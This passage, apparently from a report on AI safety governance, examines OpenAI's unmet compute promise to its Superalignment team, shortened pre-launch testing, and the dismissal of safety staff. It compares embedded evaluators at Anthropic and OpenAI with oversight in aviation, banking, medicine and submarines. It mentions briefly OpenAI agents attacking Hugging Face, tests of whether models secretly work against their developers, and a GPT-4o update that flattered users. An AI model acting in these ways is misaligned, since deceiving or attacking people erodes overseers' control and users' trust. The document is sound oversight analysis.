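Four days after his posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and that researchers who needed more in between could request extra "flex" capacity. Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20%, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and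 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

Five of the six sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work, leaving the team without its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But the sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with the chief executive. The sixth source's account, if correct, means that even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get OpenAI to deliver what it had promised.

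All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. A clause in OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to find anyone free to tell them how much compute a safety team had received. After Vox reported on the clause, Altman said that he had not known about it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The company promised to change the agreements.

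Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's criticism in a joint statement. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", but did not mention the 20%. Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about controlling later ones. That choice is defensible, but it differs from the priority OpenAI had set in 2023 for the next four years. When the company dissolved the team, it said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Under the 2023 wording, it could count any work the researchers did next towards the promise.

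### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its 20%. It could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows how many units would go to alignment each year, with their share of the company's total in brackets.

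| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

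Alignment gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous. The readings in the first two rows fit the wording best, and in both, alignment's share of compute falls below 1% by the third year even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

The example also weakens part of the case against OpenAI. If the company had spread the 20 units evenly, the team would have received only about 4 in its ten months. If most of the compute was due in the last year, OpenAI would have owed less than one unit by then. So although the team never came close to receiving 20%, that doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise. The better evidence is that managers kept refusing requests from a team whose budget was already small. A company that meant to deliver a fifth of its 2023 compute to alignment had little reason to refuse them unless it was saving the machines for later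 or for other teams, and OpenAI did not tell the team that it was.

How much a falling share of compute limits a safety team depends on its research. Five units are enough for the same experiments on small models in the fourth year as in the first. But if the company uses a third of each year's compute to train its best model, five units equal 15% of that training run in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. A team that wants to study how misbehavior changes in the largest models would fall further behind every year, even though it still received five units.

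### A promise that outsiders could check

A company could avoid most of these disputes by writing a more exact promise.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date", with no figure | All the chip-hours the company uses in the current quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | At least 20% in every quarter until June 2027 |
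| Recipient | The problem, with many teams contributing | A named team and its named partners |
| Priority in the queue | None stated | The team's jobs start before product jobs until it has had its share |
| Public reporting | None on compute | Hours requested, granted and used, published every quarter and checked by an auditor |

A safety team's priority in using computing power matters as well as its share. A team might receive 20% of a company's chip-hours but get them only at night and on holidays, or lose them whenever a product such as ChatGPT is busy. It could still run many small tests, but it would struggle to train a large model for three weeks.

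Naming the recipient of promised resources helps because almost any work on a model's behavior can be described as alignment work. RLHF made OpenAI's products more pleasant to use, so a company could count a lot of ordinary product work towards its promise. But excluding everything that improves a product would discourage researchers from making their methods useful.

Companies have some fair objections to such promises. They don't want competitors to learn how many chips they have, but they could publish percentages instead of totals. A quota can also encourage waste. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, and a team that small might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's machines sensibly. A company could let other teams use the spare hours, as long as it reported how many hours it had refused the safety team. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to give the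 people who manage severe risks enough computing power, but without figures like these the Commission would have to rely on a company's own judgment of what is enough.

### Competing for machines and engineers

Safety teams tend to lose when companies allocate computing power, even when executives take their work seriously. A company can use an hour on a chip to serve paying customers, help train the next model or test an idea about alignment. Managers can estimate what serving customers is worth and know roughly what training is worth. Alignment researchers can rarely say what a test will produce, or when, so an executive who ranks requests by expected value will usually put theirs last.

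OpenAI's researchers outside safety had the same problem in 2025 and 2026, as the company concentrated on ChatGPT. According to TechBriefly, even the teams behind its image and video generators, DALL-E and Sora, were short of resources. Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, left to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI wasn't singling out safety, and that a safety team without a protected share of compute will lose some of it whenever the main product needs more.

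A team that is short of compute can also lose staff, because good researchers leave if they can't run their experiments. Managers can then argue that the smaller team needs less compute. Transformer looked at ten contributors to a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants, leaving out administrative and communications staff. Only three still worked at OpenAI in May 2024. Several of those who left had other reasons, so the compute shortage can explain only part of the departures.

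Companies publish headcounts more readily than compute figures. Zico Kolter said about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but that figure doesn't show what they work on or whether they can get an engineer's help. Anthropic's account of its 2026 security effort is more informative, because the company said how many engineers it moved and what product work it gave up.

### Testing days

Time is often the scarcest resource before a launch, because training may finish late while the release date stays the same. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

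OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defense is reasonable for some tests. A computer can put 10,000 dangerous questions to a model overnight, and a company with enough machines can run ten such tests at once. But the company can't speed up a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle a virus, or greatly shorten the weeks an expert may need to find an unexpected way of misusing the model. If a company cuts testing from months to days, it will mostly keep the tests for dangers it already knows about.

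The same report described two ways in which OpenAI's tests could be less thorough than they looked. OpenAI had said it would train special versions of its models on dangerous material to see how much harm a determined attacker could do with them, but according to the newspaper, it had done this only to a limited extent and with older models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of some models and then released later ones. OpenAI said the tested and released versions were basically identical, and that it was confident its methods were the best available.

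David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That averages one launch every three and a half months. In his Atlantic essay of October 3, 2026, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thought necessary.

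Robinson blamed the culture more than the schedule. He thought OpenAI's approach to safety started with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. If he is right, a few more weeks of testing would not help much, because people who expect to fix faults after launch have less reason to look hard for them beforehand. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He also wanted scientists to learn, before anyone builds much more capable models, how to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

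An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it held models back when necessary, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. But Robinson was talking about the normal pace of work between such decisions. More outside testers won't help much if they also get only a few days for testing.

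### Permission to publish and to talk to outsiders

Safety researchers also need the company's permission to publish what they find. Miles Brundage gave this as one reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024. He had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He also lacked time for research he wanted to do and hoped to be less biased as an outsider. His complaints were milder than Leike's and could all have arisen without bad faith at OpenAI.

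Daniel Kokotajlo was harsher, and so was Tom Cunningham, an economist who complained in his 2025 farewell message about informally promoting OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on Kokotajlo's account.

By 2026 OpenAI's safety researchers were also arguing with managers about how much outside assessors could see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Tomek Korbak said internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate properly. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

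OpenAI then fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1. According to Financial Express, the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

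The three said the company had given them different explanations. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said managers had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. Balesni said he had removed company secrets and had permission to speak to Greenblatt. Investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and said she opened the message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

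OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs, and people who investigate leaks sometimes can't publish their evidence. Korbak has asked AI companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to outside assessors, which would protect both staff and company secrets.

The three also warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

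## Independent oversight inside the company and what other industries show

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced contracts under which four outside organizations would send embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can see some of what its employees can. This is new for AI companies, but other industries have had independent reviewers on the premises for decades. For example, banks employ chief risk officers and internal auditors, and the quality unit in a medicine factory can reject a batch.

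### The three lines model

Suppose an AI company that follows the Three Lines Model, introduced earlier, is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It would divide the work like this:

1. **First line.** The researchers and product managers who build and sell the model have to keep its risks within limits that the board has accepted.
2. **Second line.** Risk specialists, such as a preparedness team, might choose the tests and dispute a comforting reading of the results.
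3. **Third line.** Internal auditors check whether the other two groups did what they claimed and whether their methods were good enough. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Outside auditors and regulators add more checks. People in the later lines of defense usually know less about the model but depend less on those who want to launch it, so a company needs all three lines. Having one manager run two of them weakens the arrangement, as when Mia Glaese leads both research and safety at OpenAI.

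Schuett warns that directors who receive separate reports from risk staff, auditors and outside testers can tire of them and still miss a gap in what they cover. He recommends that the reviewers use the same terms and thresholds, share their findings, and write joint reports where they can.

### Chief risk officers and board committees

A chief risk officer leads the second line. She combines the risks that different teams have found, so she can spot dangers that no single team would see. Her independence depends mostly on who can dismiss her. In a strong version of the job, the board appoints her, sets her pay and meets her without the chief executive. If she thinks a model's protections are too weak, she can take her evidence to the board, and the company delays the launch until the board answers.

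Schuett separates the chief risk officer's job from that of the head of internal audit. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. For example, the chief risk officer might report that a model failed to break into a test network, and the head of audit might report that the testers gave it only an hour to try.

A board safety committee can use both reports. It could hire a few people who have tested AI models to help its part-time members ask better questions. They would read the original results, attend safety meetings and brief the directors before management does. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, and staff like these would make it less dependent on executives to learn which releases are worrying. The committee would have to hire and pay them itself, or they would have the same conflict of interest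 as everyone else at the company. They also couldn't help much if the directors understood the danger and still sided with the chief executive.

### What internal auditors would examine

In an AI company, auditors could start by examining how staff decide which dangers to test for, and compare the list with other companies' lists. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. Schuett suggests that they try to predict later results from earlier ones to learn how well results carry over to new situations. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security, and interview staff to find out whether they take the safety framework seriously or just fill in the forms.

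Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort such work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | Cost and friction | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters, refusals | High; may force staff to repeat tests before a launch | Fast, as attackers find new tricks |
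| System | Access to models and weights, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium; ordinary IT auditors can do much of it | More slowly |
| Governance | Who may approve, object or override, and whether the board hears of it | Low | Slowest |

Outside evaluators have focused on models, but several of the known failures of 2026 were in the systems around the models. Auditors could catch gaps like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms by listing every place where people use a company's models and asking who protects each one.

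Timing audits is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers make a major release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company audited yearly would make about three major releases per audit, and those between audits would rely on findings up to a year old. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different things at different intervals. For instance, a company could review decision rights once a year and check its monitoring logs continuously.

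They also prefer a mixed team of an in-house chief audit executive and outside specialists. The company can then show its most sensitive information to fewer people, or let outsiders read it only in a secure room for a limited time.

The auditors would report their findings to the board, and Schuett would also let worried employees bring concerns to the auditors. An engineer could then raise a concern without sending secrets outside the company or relying on her own manager. The auditors could take her concern to the board and advise her on her other options.

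Both papers acknowledge that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which might have added weeks or months. Executives can also win auditors over informally. The most immediate obstacle may be a lack of expertise, because very few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. Until enough people have both skills, auditors may focus on whether a form is signed because they can't judge the test it describes.

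### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators usually saw what a company chose to show them and sometimes needed its permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the results. On September 12, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

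Later that month, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture would send specialists from its AI business, Faculty, who would have access "comparable to an employee's". The two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should not own shares in the developer it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that test, but a firm that is building a new business alongside Anthropic has more to lose from a damning report than a non-profit does.

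The same October 15 update announced that METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

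These terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

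Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people would struggle just to read everything a frontier developer's staff produce (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). A larger difference is that bank examiners work for the government and can't be sent away by the bank, while Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

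### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task and different terms. The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and on the longer extracts that Mowshowitz quotes.

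| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
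| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavorable. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but they probably wouldn't know what it was.

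Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report her manager is therefore unlikely to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

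Critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than that proposal. Anthropic had already given METR much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI can't easily argue that such access is impractical. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn also called the program a retreat from the promise.

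An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. The spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The new terms improve on OpenAI's own record. After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators had six days on site in total and so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

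Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's work is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Transluce, though, hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and learn how OpenAI uses test results to decide on releases.

No embedded evaluator at either company is known to have the right to delay a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo's own agreement, warned that such evaluations might not accomplish much if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

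### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

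NASA set up a version of this and revised it in 2006. Before the accident, a program could weigh the risk of flying with a part that didn't meet a technical requirement against its own schedule. Now the program manager has to get an exception from an engineer outside the program. If the two disagree, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

The arrangement was tested publicly in the summer of 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. The two men could escalate their objections but not veto the launch, yet it was publicly known that they had objected and that Griffin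 had taken responsibility for the decision.

The technical authority's power comes from its separate funding and its control over exceptions to written requirements. AI companies could easily copy the funding. Their safety frameworks already contain written requirements, but executives who want the launch usually decide whether a model meets them. An AI company could also publish its safety chief's recommendation with each launch, which would have almost no downside for the company unless it had overruled her.

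### SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program

The submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. The Navy created the SUBSAFE certification program that December. It had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915. The only one it has lost since creating the program, USS Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE certified.

SUBSAFE covers only two things, keeping water out and getting back to the surface if water comes in. For every part that matters to either, the shipyard must have evidence that someone else can check, such as the inspection record for a weld. If the record is missing, staff have to treat the weld as unproven, even if everybody thinks it is fine, and the submarine can be kept in port without anyone having to show that it is dangerous.

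The Navy also separates three jobs. A program manager builds the submarine on time and within budget, a technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety and quality group checks that the shipyard followed the rules. The manager can pick the cheapest design, but only from those the technical authority accepts.

Six decades without losing a certified submarine is good evidence that the program works, although better designs and training must have contributed, and some of the boats lost before 1963 were primitive. The Navy also has an advantage that AI companies lack, since it doesn't lose customers when a submarine stays in port.

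AI companies have no equivalent of the weld record. An independent reviewer could reject Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 as too weak, but she couldn't say what evidence would be enough, because nobody has agreed on a standard. Reviewers could apply the Navy's rule to narrower questions. For example, a company could refuse to run a model in any test environment until someone had produced evidence that the environment was cut off from the internet.

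### The quality unit in a medicine factory

American rules require every medicine manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject each batch. Its staff test samples for strength and purity, compare the results with written specifications and check the production records. If a batch fails, the head of production can't ship it. In the European Union, a named "qualified person" must certify each batch and may be personally liable for certifying one improperly.

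The unit's power to reject a batch is the closest of these precedents to a veto, and the unit can use it routinely for three reasons. The manufacturer agrees the specifications with the regulator before production starts, so nobody has to argue about what counts as pure enough. A medicine made in breach of the rules is legally adulterated and therefore illegal to sell. Each batch is also one of many, so rejecting one rarely threatens the business.

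A quality unit can still fail if the company is dishonest. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug manufacturer, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicines, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The authorities learned largely from a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, that staff had falsified test data. The formal right to reject a batch was not enough without people outside the company who could act on a warning.

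AI companies have neither agreed specifications nor a regulator that checks each release against them. A new frontier model is also much more expensive to reject than a batch of pills. But companies update existing models often, and withholding an update costs little. A quality unit could have rejected the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, after expert testers complained. OpenAI would have lost little by keeping the old version for another few weeks.

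### Bank risk officers

Banking is the only one of these industries in which researchers have compared many companies with stronger and weaker internal reviewers. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It scored each on the standing of its risk managers, including whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

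Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied how 372 American banks performed in the financial crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), followed 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. It suggests that many of these officers wanted to use derivatives to increase profits, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk, like the reviewer in the earlier example who relaxes because a second one will also check.

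These findings can all be true, because appointing a risk officer is different from giving her high standing and access to the board. But none of the studies assigned risk officers at random. A cautious chief executive may pay his risk officer well and also make fewer bad loans, in which case the officer's position has less effect than it seems to. Profits and bad loans are also much easier to count than near-catastrophes at an AI company.

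Since the 2008 financial crisis, American rules have required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A bank that ignores its risk officer also has to answer to government examiners. These safeguards can fail, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, which had no chief risk officer for most of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open findings from examiners. The examiners had found many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them in time.

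OpenAI left its head of preparedness post empty for even longer, and it had no examiner to object. Governments can act against AI companies after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make executives listen more carefully to their safety staff, but it doesn't give the staff anyone to contact before a launch.

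### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do this on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint Boeing's reviewers, who dealt with the agency directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them.

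The system failed even though the reviewers had detailed standards and the backing of a powerful regulator. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had not fully informed the FAA about the software. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the reviewers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

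Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA now has to approve each reviewer a large manufacturer appoints, and a manager who puts undue pressure on a reviewer can be fined.

OpenAI's assessors are more independent than Boeing's reviewers were, since they work for other organizations, whose managers decide their careers. But OpenAI controls much of what they see and whom they can talk to, and who joins some of the teams. No government agency expects their report, either. If regulators start to rely on embedded evaluators, as the FAA relied on Boeing's staff, they will themselves need to approve the evaluators and keep enough experts on staff to notice when a report is wrong.
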